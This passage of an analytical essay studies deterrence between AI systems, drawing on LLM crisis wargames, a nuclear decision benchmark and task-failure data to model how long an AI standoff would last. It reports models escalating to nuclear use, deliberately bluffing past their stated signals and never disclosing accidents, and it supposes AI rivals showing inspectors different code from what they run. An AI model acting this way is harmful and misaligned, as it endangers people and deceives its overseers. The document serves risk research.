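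These lengths are a poor guide to how long each model could sustain a standoff. They come from only one game per model, each in a different scenario: a rising power challenging a declining one for Claude, a race for minerals for Gemini, and a test of alliances for GPT-5.2. The model seems to matter, since GPT-5.2 against Claude lasted only 19 turns in the alliance scenario and Claude against Gemini only 16. But most games ended because one side had gained enough territory, which is not a deterrence failure.

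The failure rate depends on which events count:

| Event counted as failure | Games | Share of games | 95% range for the true share | Even odds of a failure by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use | 20 of 21 | 95% | 76–99.9% | 1st crisis |
| Strategic nuclear war, including by accident | 3 of 21 | 14% | 3–36% | 5th crisis |
| Strategic nuclear war by choice | 1 of 21 | 5% | 0.1–24% | 15th crisis |

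The first row probably overstates nuclear use, because two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities, not strikes. Strategic nuclear war is the only option that clearly counts as a large attack. Lundgren's estimate for human leaders, 7.5 per cent in a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, lies between the last two rows, so the models did not do obviously worse at that level. But they were much more likely to use smaller nuclear weapons, which no government has done in a crisis with a nuclear rival.

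Every game starts in the middle of a crisis, so the results can't be used to estimate how often AI rivals would get into one. Three strategic wars occurred in 329 turns, or about one per 110 turns. Because a turn has no fixed length and could represent a day or a second, this can't be converted into a rate per year.

### Threats and deadlines

Nuclear threats usually did not make a rival retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of tactical use, the rate was 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. Explicit conditional threats had a similar rate to nuclear-level actions overall, at 27 per cent (77 of 285).

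The 25 per cent figure counts only retreats, but deterrence just requires that the rival does not attack. A rival that stays where it is may be responding to the threat, so deterrence did not necessarily fail the other 75 per cent of the time. The figure is more worrying for ending a crisis that has already begun, because one side has to back down. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, and only about 7 per cent of choices returned forces to their starting positions.

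Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. All three strategic wars happened in games with deadlines. This fits Fearon's account of why a declining rival attacks. Two AI systems in a race could face many such deadlines.

The wording of the scenarios may explain part of the effect. One told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Another said that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) concludes more cautiously that testing a model in a single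 scenario may not be enough.

### Accidents that the designer put in

Accidental escalation happened in 18 of the 21 games, or 86 per cent. Payne built these accidents into the simulation to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program could replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The program told the side whose action it had replaced that this was an accident, but the rival saw only the action.

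The main text describes the probability as small. An appendix gives it as 5, 10 or 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action, depending on whether the risk of miscalculation was assessed as low, medium or high. The average game had about 14 such actions. At 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one accident is 77 per cent, and at 15 per cent it is 90 per cent. The rule therefore explains the 86 per cent without any mistake by a model, although the models raised the chance of an accident by choosing nuclear-level actions so often.

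Press reports nevertheless presented the accidents as the models' own errors. Slashdot quoted New Scientist as saying that the models "made mistakes in the fog of war". TechSpot wrote that they chose actions beyond what they had described as appropriate in their own reasoning. The Jerusalem Post blamed their "aggressive impulses", although it also reported that an accident rule had triggered two of the three strategic wars.

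In one of those wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below strategic war, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below. The program turned both choices into attacks on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, the top rung. Payne explains this, but elsewhere in the paper writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that rung.

The rule pushed results toward escalation, because accidents could only move a side up the ladder. A real accident can also leave a side doing less than it intended, as when a missile fails to launch. The first and last nuclear rungs are only nine steps apart, so a single accident could cover a third of the distance.

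Accidents also make it harder to compare the models. Claude never reached strategic war, but it reached the level two rungs below it ten times. If accidental jumps of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, each choice at that level had a 3 to 10 per cent chance of becoming strategic war. Over ten such choices, the chance of at least one strategic war would be 29 to 65 per cent, so Claude may have avoided it partly by luck.

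Including accidents was still reasonable, because a system that goes to the second-highest rung in a world where accidents happen is taking a serious risk. But Payne chose the accident rate, so the simulation is not evidence of how often accidents would happen in a real standoff. The one strategic war that a model chose to start is a better measure of what the models would do, although a single event is very weak evidence.

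After an accidental escalation, the program prompted the models to consider telling the rival that it was unintended, but no model ever told its rival this. Rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this a known human bias, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and not their circumstances.

However, rivals would often have been right to assume intent. In the middle of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions exceeded its signals 70 per cent of the time, and accidents could explain at most 15 percentage points of that. When Claude went further than it had announced, it therefore did so deliberately at least three-quarters of the time. Because the models bluffed so often, a rival would have found it hard to believe an honest report of an accident.

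### Whether the games are evidence about anything real

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating crisis games between language models as wargames is a "category error". Researchers use wargames to study how people make decisions under pressure, and the players' discussion afterwards is part of the evidence. Games between language models provide data about the models but reveal little about how a human crisis would unfold.

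That is a strong objection to using the results to predict what governments would do. It matters less for a standoff between AI systems, where the aim is to measure how the models themselves behave. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can help measure this.

Panda and Reddie's explanation for the escalation is a bigger problem for forecasting. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models' aggression comes partly from this imbalance in their training texts, and different texts could change it.

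Nobody has established that this is the cause. League and Dawson (2026) ran another game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and titled their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance, but cannot test this without access to OpenAI's training data.

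Other simulations have produced more restraint. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and often stayed limited. Exercises with human players, run by the same researcher, gave similar results. Differences between games may therefore come from the scenario and scoring as much as from the models.

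Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy without an auditable case for its safety. One danger is that a model may also act as referee, so its own wording decides what happens in the simulated world. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to settle each turn. Matlin considers open-ended games useful for exposing failures in AI agents. This requires far less realism than predicting a failure rate, because a single disastrous game is enough to show that a failure is possible.

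### A larger test with single decisions

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had models answer separate prompts instead of playing an interactive game, which let the team collect far more data. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

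In the escalation scenarios, models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The country that the models were advising affected their choices more than the sentences added to the prompt. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

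Repetition could explain much of the gap between nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and in 95 per cent of Payne's games. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Payne's scoring also rewarded escalation, and each model faced a rival that might escalate first.

The benchmark is limited because it has no human comparison group and did not let models negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, states in its announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), that AI should not make nuclear decisions at all. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one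 is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and is more concerned about models that advise people.

### Why it matters that answers vary

The same model often answered the same prompt differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a demanding test, since a model that gives its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time will give it in all five runs only 44 per cent of the time. More worryingly, 24 per cent of prompts received a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models showed only a slight preference for any position, so the shuffling probably explains little of the variation.

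An AI model's choices can vary randomly between runs, so a few tests can miss a rare decision to attack that becomes likely over repeated use. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of attacking each time it faces a certain situation. There is a 90 per cent chance that it would not attack in any of five test runs. If the situation came up 100 times, the chance of at least one attack would be 87 per cent.

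A fast system may also reconsider the same crisis repeatedly. At one decision a minute, it would make 1,440 decisions a day. Even if the chance of attacking were only one in 10,000 each time, it would have a 13 per cent chance of attacking within a day, and it could not undo the attack if its next decision were against attacking. People also reconsider their decisions, but far less often.

Designers can reduce this kind of error by asking the model several times. If a system attacks only when at least three of five independent runs favour it, a 2 per cent chance of attack per run falls to about one in 13,000 overall. Voting doesn't help with a model that consistently favours attack. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and chose nuclear use most often. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers were to prompts that it sometimes answered without choosing a nuclear option.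 Voting would therefore probably reduce DeepSeek's nuclear choices more than Gemini's.

### Failure rates on long tasks

Another way to study repeated decisions is to measure how AI agents handle long tasks. METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tested how often AI agents completed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes.

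In 2025, Ord suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task. This explained the decline in success on longer tasks about as well as METR's own curve. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of steps, that failing at any step can ruin the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

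If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be 32 per cent of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 25 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was generally between 17 and 25 per cent. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

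Hamilton's curves, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the idea in 2026, have an extra number for how the rate changes. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a rate that falls as the task goes on. Ord gives about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the one at which the odds are even:

| Pattern of failure | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task |
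|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Typical AI agent (0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling curve, so the curve cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during any one task. Zhao tested this with repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate within a task is constant, the chance that two attempts both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. The matching task would be more than twice as long if the rate falls, and less than twice as long if it rises.

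For leading models in METR's newer data, the matching task was typically only about 1.4 times as long. This suggests failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, perhaps because errors compound. But the evidence for a rising failure rate disappears if the analysis uses only tasks on which METR timed people directly. The result could also mean that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for AI. Zhao found no good evidence of a falling failure rate for any model.

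Ord's constant failure rate is therefore a rough description of tasks of middling length, and nobody has shown whether the true rate rises or falls during a task. The constant rate is a poor guide to the very high reliability that a standoff would need. Most errors in managing a standoff would also be harmless or reversible, so failing a task is much less serious than starting a war. To estimate the rate of attacks from the rate of task failures, researchers would need to know what share of errors leads to an attack, which none of these tests measures.

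### Applying the results to later systems

The percentages will become outdated. Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. A later system may have different training, tools and instructions. Two systems protecting their own existence would also have something to lose, unlike a model playing a fictional president. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Slashdot, suggested that AI models may not understand stakes as people do.

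The tests can be reused on new systems more easily than the results can be applied to them. Engineers could give any new system the same crises with and without a deadline, with accidents switched on and off, and with different rewards for winning. Large samples would be easy to produce. If a system played about 3,000 games without starting a large attack, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it starts one in fewer than one crisis in 1,000. At the length of Payne's games, that is about 110 million words, which 33 copies of Claude Opus 5 could write in a day at its standard speed. Making the games realistic would be much harder, as it is with replayed alarms.

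Trends in AI ability only partly predict how models will behave in crises. METR found that the task lengths at which agents succeeded 50 and 80 per cent of the time both doubled about every seven months. If errors in crises, such as misreadings and slips, halved at the same pace, they would be about 1,000 times rarer after six years. Deliberate escalation might not become rarer, because it is not necessarily an error. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its rivals' moves more accurately than the other models did, but was also one of the most aggressive. A later system could make a hundredth as many mistakes and still attack more often if its goals or instructions rewarded attacking.

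## Allowing for falling risk and peaceful exits

AI rivals would keep changing, so the failure rate of a standoff between them would probably change too. If that rate fell fast enough, the standoff might never fail. The standoff could also end peacefully before it failed.

### How fast the risk has to fall

A standoff has some chance of never failing if its yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years and no single year is certain to bring failure. The chance of failure during any stretch of years is at most the sum of the risks in those years. If the full total is finite, the risks remaining after some year must add up to less than, say, 10 per cent, so a standoff that reaches that year has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing. If the total is infinite, the standoff is certain to fail eventually, because its chance of surviving is at most exp(−sum of the risks so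 far), which approaches zero as the sum grows.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the continuous version of this rule to study whether technology will destroy civilisation:

chance of never failing = exp(−cumulative risk),

where cumulative risk is the failure rate added up over all time.

Deterrence can be certain to fail eventually even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half that in the second year, a third of the first-year risk in the third, and so on. The sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so failure is certain eventually, although the chance of it takes about a million trillion trillion years to reach 50 per cent. If the risk instead falls to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third, and so on, a formula in *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks,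 2008) gives only a 1.6 per cent chance of ever failing.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, considered a risk that falls by the same proportion every year. They showed that the eventual chance of war then stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current value each year, the total is

0.01 + 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.95² + … = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2,

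and the chance of ever failing is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent each year, the total is 1 and the chance is about 63 per cent. Eubanks expresses the same result as "years at risk". The first standoff faces as much risk over its whole future as one that spends 20 years at a constant 1 per cent, and the second as much as one that spends 100.

Chance that deterrence ever fails, for three starting risks within the range that the nuclear record suggests:

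| Starting yearly risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 2% | 87% | 33% | 18% |

Avenhaus and colleagues also describe a contrary case, in which the yearly reduction shrinks at a constant rate and the chance of war approaches 1 over time. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 5 per cent in the first year, but each later reduction is a tenth smaller than the one before (4.5 per cent, then 4.05 per cent). The risk levels off at about 0.6 per cent a year, and the chance of having failed reaches 50 per cent by about year 109. After 20 years that chance is 14 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the risk keeps falling by 5 per cent a year, so nobody could tell from the early record which path a standoff was on. The case with shrinking reductions is probably more realistic, because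 engineers tend to fix the easiest problems first.

Any part of the risk that never falls also makes failure certain eventually, as Eubanks points out with the example of a comet striking the planet. For AI rivals, this constant risk might come from third parties or natural causes of false alarms. It may not matter for a long time, though, because a constant 0.05 per cent a year adds only about 5 per cent a century.

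### What would lower the risk between AI rivals

Many safety measures lower the risk once but don't keep lowering it. In 1986, Wallace and colleagues urged the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times and improve crisis communication. AI rivals might remove the attack code they had planted in each other's networks and keep a direct channel open. If these steps cut a constant risk from 1 to 0.25 per cent a year, the median time before deterrence failed would rise from 69 years to 277, but it would still be certain to fail eventually.

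A direct channel helps only if the rivals use it and trust the messages, and the models in Payne's simulated crises never told a rival about an accident. Mutual inspection might help, because a system that could run a copy of its rival could check whether a particular fault would have produced the attack it had just seen. But a rival that can find a fault can also exploit it. A system might also show inspectors different code from the code it runs, so they would need access to the hardware as well.

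A steady supply of new safeguards could keep the total risk finite. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on hard drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and rebuilds any that fail. The data then has a 29 per cent chance of surviving for ever. By the same arithmetic, AI rivals would have a 29 per cent chance of never failing if they made one potentially fatal error a year, started with one safeguard that stops half of all errors, and added another like it every year.

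This works only if the safeguards fail independently. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the space shuttle Challenger as a counterexample. Each rubber seal in its booster rockets had a backup, but in 1986 the failure of a primary seal made its backup fail too. Confidence in the backup had also contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. Leveson and colleagues consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety, and prefer to remove the hazard. For AI rivals, that would mean giving up a weapon that can strike within seconds instead of adding more checks on its use.

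### Whether organisations learn from near misses

Air travel is an example of a risk that has fallen at a fairly steady rate. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the risk of death per passenger boarding has fallen by about 7 per cent a year for half a century, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

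A broader measure shows less recent progress. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Its full report gives an average of 1.31 for the ten years to 2025. Most of these accidents killed nobody, so both measures can be right, but the flat accident rate is a reason to doubt that the 7 per cent improvement will continue indefinitely.

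Airlines also had crashes to learn from, whereas the first deterrence failure ends a standoff. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines also learn from near misses. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

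If AI rivals learned in the same way, they would respond to something like the NORAD training tape, which put a massive false attack on the screens, but ignore an inconspicuous fault that happened to do no harm. They might do better than airlines because they could record every fault and replay it under slightly worse conditions, although somebody would still have to decide that a harmless fault was worth replaying.

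People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers saw seal damage on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues expect similar pressure at AI companies, where each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards before the next. They chose three unusually well-documented disasters, so the cases show how organisations drift into danger but not how often that drift ends in failure. An AI system that has bluffed its way through ten crises could likewise conclude that the risk is acceptable.

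Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent such failures. In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. The opposing school studies "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features this school credits for their safety, including backup channels, constant training, learning from near misses and letting the people closest to a danger act on it. Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that backups, discipline and trial and error had not produced a safe nuclear arsenal.

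Leveson and colleagues think both schools classify systems badly. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous group, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although manufacturing includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have high accident rates. The high-reliability researchers also misclassified air traffic control, describing it as tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct mistakes.

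This finding seems the most useful for AI rivals because it makes the risk depend on choices that they or their designers control. Two systems that can survive an attack and wait an hour before responding have some of the slack that protects air traffic. They would lose that slack if they had to retaliate within seconds, and a better safety culture would probably not make up for the loss. Local authority to act would also need limits. For example, each copy of a system could be allowed to stop an attack but not to start one.

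### What would raise the risk again

New weapons can undo years of improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides spend more. Suppose a system's software has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. There is a 99 per cent chance that they find different flaws, in which case the attack works. Once the defender has found and repaired all 100, the attacker has none left to exploit. But every major rewrite adds new flaws, so a system that keeps rebuilding itself may never reach that stage.

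Replacing either system raises a similar problem. Suppose the annual risk falls by 5 per cent a year, but a new system takes over every 20 years and resets it to 1 per cent. Each 20-year cycle then carries a 12 per cent chance of failure, and the cumulative chance of failure reaches 50 per cent by about year 106. If a replacement comes every five years and keeps most of what its predecessor learned, the annual risk can still fall over time, provided each replacement raises it by less than 29 per cent. Barkett and colleagues recommend that every new generation of AI have its own evidence of safety, with earlier successes serving as "precedent rather than proof".

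In Fearon's model, a shift in power can give the declining side a reason to attack. A very large shift can also remove the stronger side's reason to hold back because, as Goldstein notes, the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. He proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent sudden shifts in power between AI and humanity. AI rivals could agree to a similar cap.

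However, a complete freeze would also stop improvements that depend on new technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a civilisation that stops developing stays at its current level of risk until disaster comes. The 2025 version of their paper finds that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high, partly because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. That argument is weaker for a standoff, because each rival may spend its new wealth on weapons. Capping attack capabilities while leaving both sides free to improve their sensors would avoid some of the dangers of a full freeze.

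### When learning keeps up with speed

Speed does not change the eventual chance of failure if the rivals learn from each crisis. Suppose the first crisis has a 1 per cent chance of ending in failure. The chance that deterrence ever fails then depends on whether later crises become safer with experience or with calendar time:

| How the risk per crisis falls | One crisis a year | 100 crises a year |
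|---|---|---|
| 5% with each crisis | 18% | 18% |
| 5% with each calendar year | 18% | Over 99.9% |

In the first row, about 90% of the total risk comes in the first 45 crises. Those crises would take 45 years at one a year, but less than six months at 100 a year. In the second row, the slower rivals face only a few dozen crises before the risk becomes small, while the faster ones face thousands.

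Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach similar conclusions about technology. If progress consists of a fixed series of risky experiments, doing them sooner changes only the date of any disaster. But speeding up dangerous technologies without speeding up safety measures can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one. The total can also grow if risky steps are more dangerous when they overlap. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles. Crises between AI rivals might interact this way, since an alarm in one dispute could look more convincing during another.

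AI rivals would probably fall between the two rows of the table. They could correct an error in their reasoning or share a warning about it within minutes, but new sensors, separate power supplies and safer chips would take months or years to build. Air travel shows how growing activity can offset the safety gains from learning. If the number of flights grew by more than 7.5 per cent a year, deaths would rise even though the risk per boarding fell by 7 per cent a year.

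One clear advantage of speed is that it can shorten the time rivals are exposed to calendar risk. If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years and the calendar risk is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of failure from that risk is 22 per cent. If the rivals get through the same stage in six months, the chance is about 0.25 per cent.

### The race between failure and a peaceful exit

A peaceful exit, by agreement, merger or disarmament, can end a standoff before the risk has fallen very far. Let *f* be the failure rate and *e* the rate of peaceful exit, both constant. In any short interval, the chances of the two endings are in the ratio *f* to *e*, so the chance that failure comes first is

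*f* / (*f* + *e*).

With a failure rate of 1 per cent a year and a peaceful exit rate of 2 per cent a year, failure comes first one time in three, and the standoff lasts 33 years on average. If the failure rate falls by 5 per cent a year, the chance that failure comes first drops to about 13 per cent.

Multiplying both rates by the same number leaves the chance unchanged and only brings the ending forward. The chance does change if one rate grows more than the other:

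| Failure rate multiplied by | Exit rate multiplied by | Chance that failure comes first | Average length of standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33 years |
| 100 | 100 | 33% | 4 months |
| 100 | 10 | 83% | 10 months |
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 1 year |
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 6 months |

The nuclear record provides almost no evidence about the ratio between the two rates. In 77 years, the United States and Russia have not had a nuclear war, but they have not fully exited deterrence either, because both still have their weapons. China and the Soviet Union may be the closest case to an exit. They fought on the Ussuri in 1969 and later settled their border by treaty, but both kept their arsenals.

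An exit might not be permanent, either. If half of all agreements soon collapsed and returned the rivals to the standoff, the effective exit rate in the first row would fall from 2 to 1 per cent, and the chance of failure coming first would rise from a third to a half.

An exit that is safe for the two systems could be bad for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system controls the future, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good result, whereas a large population of systems would probably include some that sided with people. A merger of two rivals would end the danger of war between them, but could leave people with no other system to set against the merged one.

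### Whether agreement would speed up as much as crises

AI systems would probably bargain quickly, since they could compare thousands of draft treaties in a day without waiting for elections or summits. They might also be able to prove their intentions in ways that governments cannot, by inspecting each other or jointly building a successor. Near misses might speed up agreement too. The Strategist suggests that an accidental conflict that stays limited may lead both sides to take steps that make a larger war less likely. If most crises had this effect, more crises would also mean more peaceful exits.

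The limited evidence from AI models is less encouraging. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, although the scoring rewarded escalation. Thinking faster would not by itself make either side trust the other to keep a deal. If the balance of power shifts every few months, a treaty may be out of date before inspectors finish their first visit.

Reaching agreement also involves stages that faster thinking cannot shorten much. Suppose human-led rivals would take an average of 50 years to reach a peaceful exit, with 30 years spent bargaining, 15 building and testing an inspection system, and five winning political approval. If AI systems bargained 100 times faster but the other stages took as long as before, the total would fall to about 20 years, and the exit rate would rise only about 2.5-fold, from 2 to 5 per cent a year. If crises came 100 times as often and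 the failure rate rose from 1 to 100 per cent a year, failure would come first about 95 per cent of the time.

The result reverses if crises speed up less than peaceful exits do. In a dispute over territory or chip factories, crises might become no more than twice as frequent because they depend on physical events. At twice the frequency, the failure rate would be 2 per cent a year and the exit rate 5 per cent, so failure would come first 29 per cent of the time, slightly less often than at human speed.

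Crises over software would probably speed up more than agreements, because such crises need little besides computing, while a treaty between systems that can hide code needs on-site inspectors. The rivals could narrow the gap by doing the slow work during a calm period. They could install sensors in each other's data centres and ask the people responsible to approve standard terms that the systems could adopt within minutes of a crisis starting.

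## A full worked estimate and the reliability a long standoff needs

Five inputs are enough to estimate how long deterrence between two AI systems would last: the yearly risk for human-led rivals, the share of that risk that comes from decisions, how many times faster the AI systems decide, the change in errors per decision, and the rate at which standoffs end peacefully. Evidence exists for some of these, but the others are little more than guesses.

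A middle case starts from a risk of 1 per cent a year at human speed, Hellman's order-of-magnitude estimate for full-scale nuclear war. Suppose calendar risk accounts for 0.1 per cent a year and decision risk for 0.9 per cent. The AI systems make 100 times as many decisions as people would and get each one wrong a tenth as often, so decision risk rises tenfold, to 9 per cent a year. Calendar risk stays the same, so the total is 9.1 per cent. At that rate, deterrence has even odds of failing within 7.6 years. If peaceful exits come at 10 per cent a year, the chance that failure comes first is 48 per cent, and the standoff lasts about five years on average.

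| Input or result | Short-lived case | Middle case | Long-lived case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk at human speed | 2% | 1% | 0.05% | Sourced: estimates of nuclear risk |
| Share that is decision risk | 90% | 90% | 90% | Assumed |
| Speed-up factor | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 sourced from current AI speeds, 100 assumed |
| Errors per decision | Same as people | A tenth | A tenth | Assumed |
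| Peaceful exits per year | 2% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
| **Failure rate per year** | 180% | 9.1% | 0.095% | Calculated |
| **Median lifetime without an exit** | 4.6 months | 7.6 years | 730 years | Calculated |
| **Chance that failure comes before an exit** | 99% | 48% | 0.5% | Calculated |

The 0.05 and 2 per cent are the ends of the range that the nuclear record suggests for one pair of human-led rivals. The 90 per cent share for decision risk is probably too high, since Lundgren's Cold War figures suggested a quarter to a half. If the share were a quarter, the middle case would have a failure rate of 3.25 per cent a year and a median lifetime of 21 years. No measurement supports the tenfold cut in errors, because nobody has an error rate for AI models in simulated crises that can be compared with a government's.

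### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Median lifetime | Chance that failure comes before an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up factor | 2 to 1,000 | 248 years to 9 months | 3% to 90% |
| Errors per decision | A hundredth of people's to the same | 69 years to 9 months | 9% to 90% |
| Yearly risk at human speed | 0.05% to 2% | 152 years to 3.8 years | 4% to 65% |
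| Share that is decision risk | 25% to 100% | 21 years to 6.9 years | 25% to 50% |
| Peaceful exits per year | 50% to 1% | 7.6 years throughout | 15% to 90% |

The speed-up factor affects the median lifetime most, mainly because its plausible range is so wide. The same proportional change in errors per decision has an equal effect, because the formula multiplies the two together. Halving either one nearly doubles the median lifetime, while halving calendar risk adds only about two weeks.

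The speed-up factor may also be the easiest input to control. If people had to approve every step, the factor might fall to 2, which would give a median lifetime of 248 years. But a system that waits for approval may lose to one that does not, so both rivals would have to accept the delay.

Nobody knows which of the three cases is closest to the truth. If each is equally likely, and peaceful exits are left out, a standoff has a 46 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting a century. Almost all of the 30 per cent comes from the long-lived case, so it depends mostly on how likely that case is.

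The three cases also assume constant failure rates. If the middle case's rate halved every year instead, the chance of deterrence ever failing would be only about 17 per cent. The yearly risk would still never reach zero, a point The Strategist attributes to advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons.

### Working backwards from a century

A designer could instead choose how long the standoff should last and calculate how reliable the systems need to be. Suppose the aim is a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years, with 1,000 crises a year. The systems then have to get through 100,000 crises, and the chance of failure in each can be at most

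1 − 0.9^(1/100,000) = 0.00000105,

or about one in a million. In the middle case, a decision risk of 9 per cent a year spread over 1,000 crises is about one failure in 11,000. The systems would therefore have to become about 85 times as reliable.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is no more than one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The requirement depends heavily on the number of crises:

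| Crises per year | Highest acceptable chance of failure per crisis | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 5,700 |
| 50 | 1 in 47,000 | 142,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 950,000 | 2.8 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 95 million | 284 million |

The top row is 100 times the rate of Cuban crises that Hellman counted. The 1,000 crises a year used here is an assumption, and a high one if "crisis" means something as serious as October 1962.

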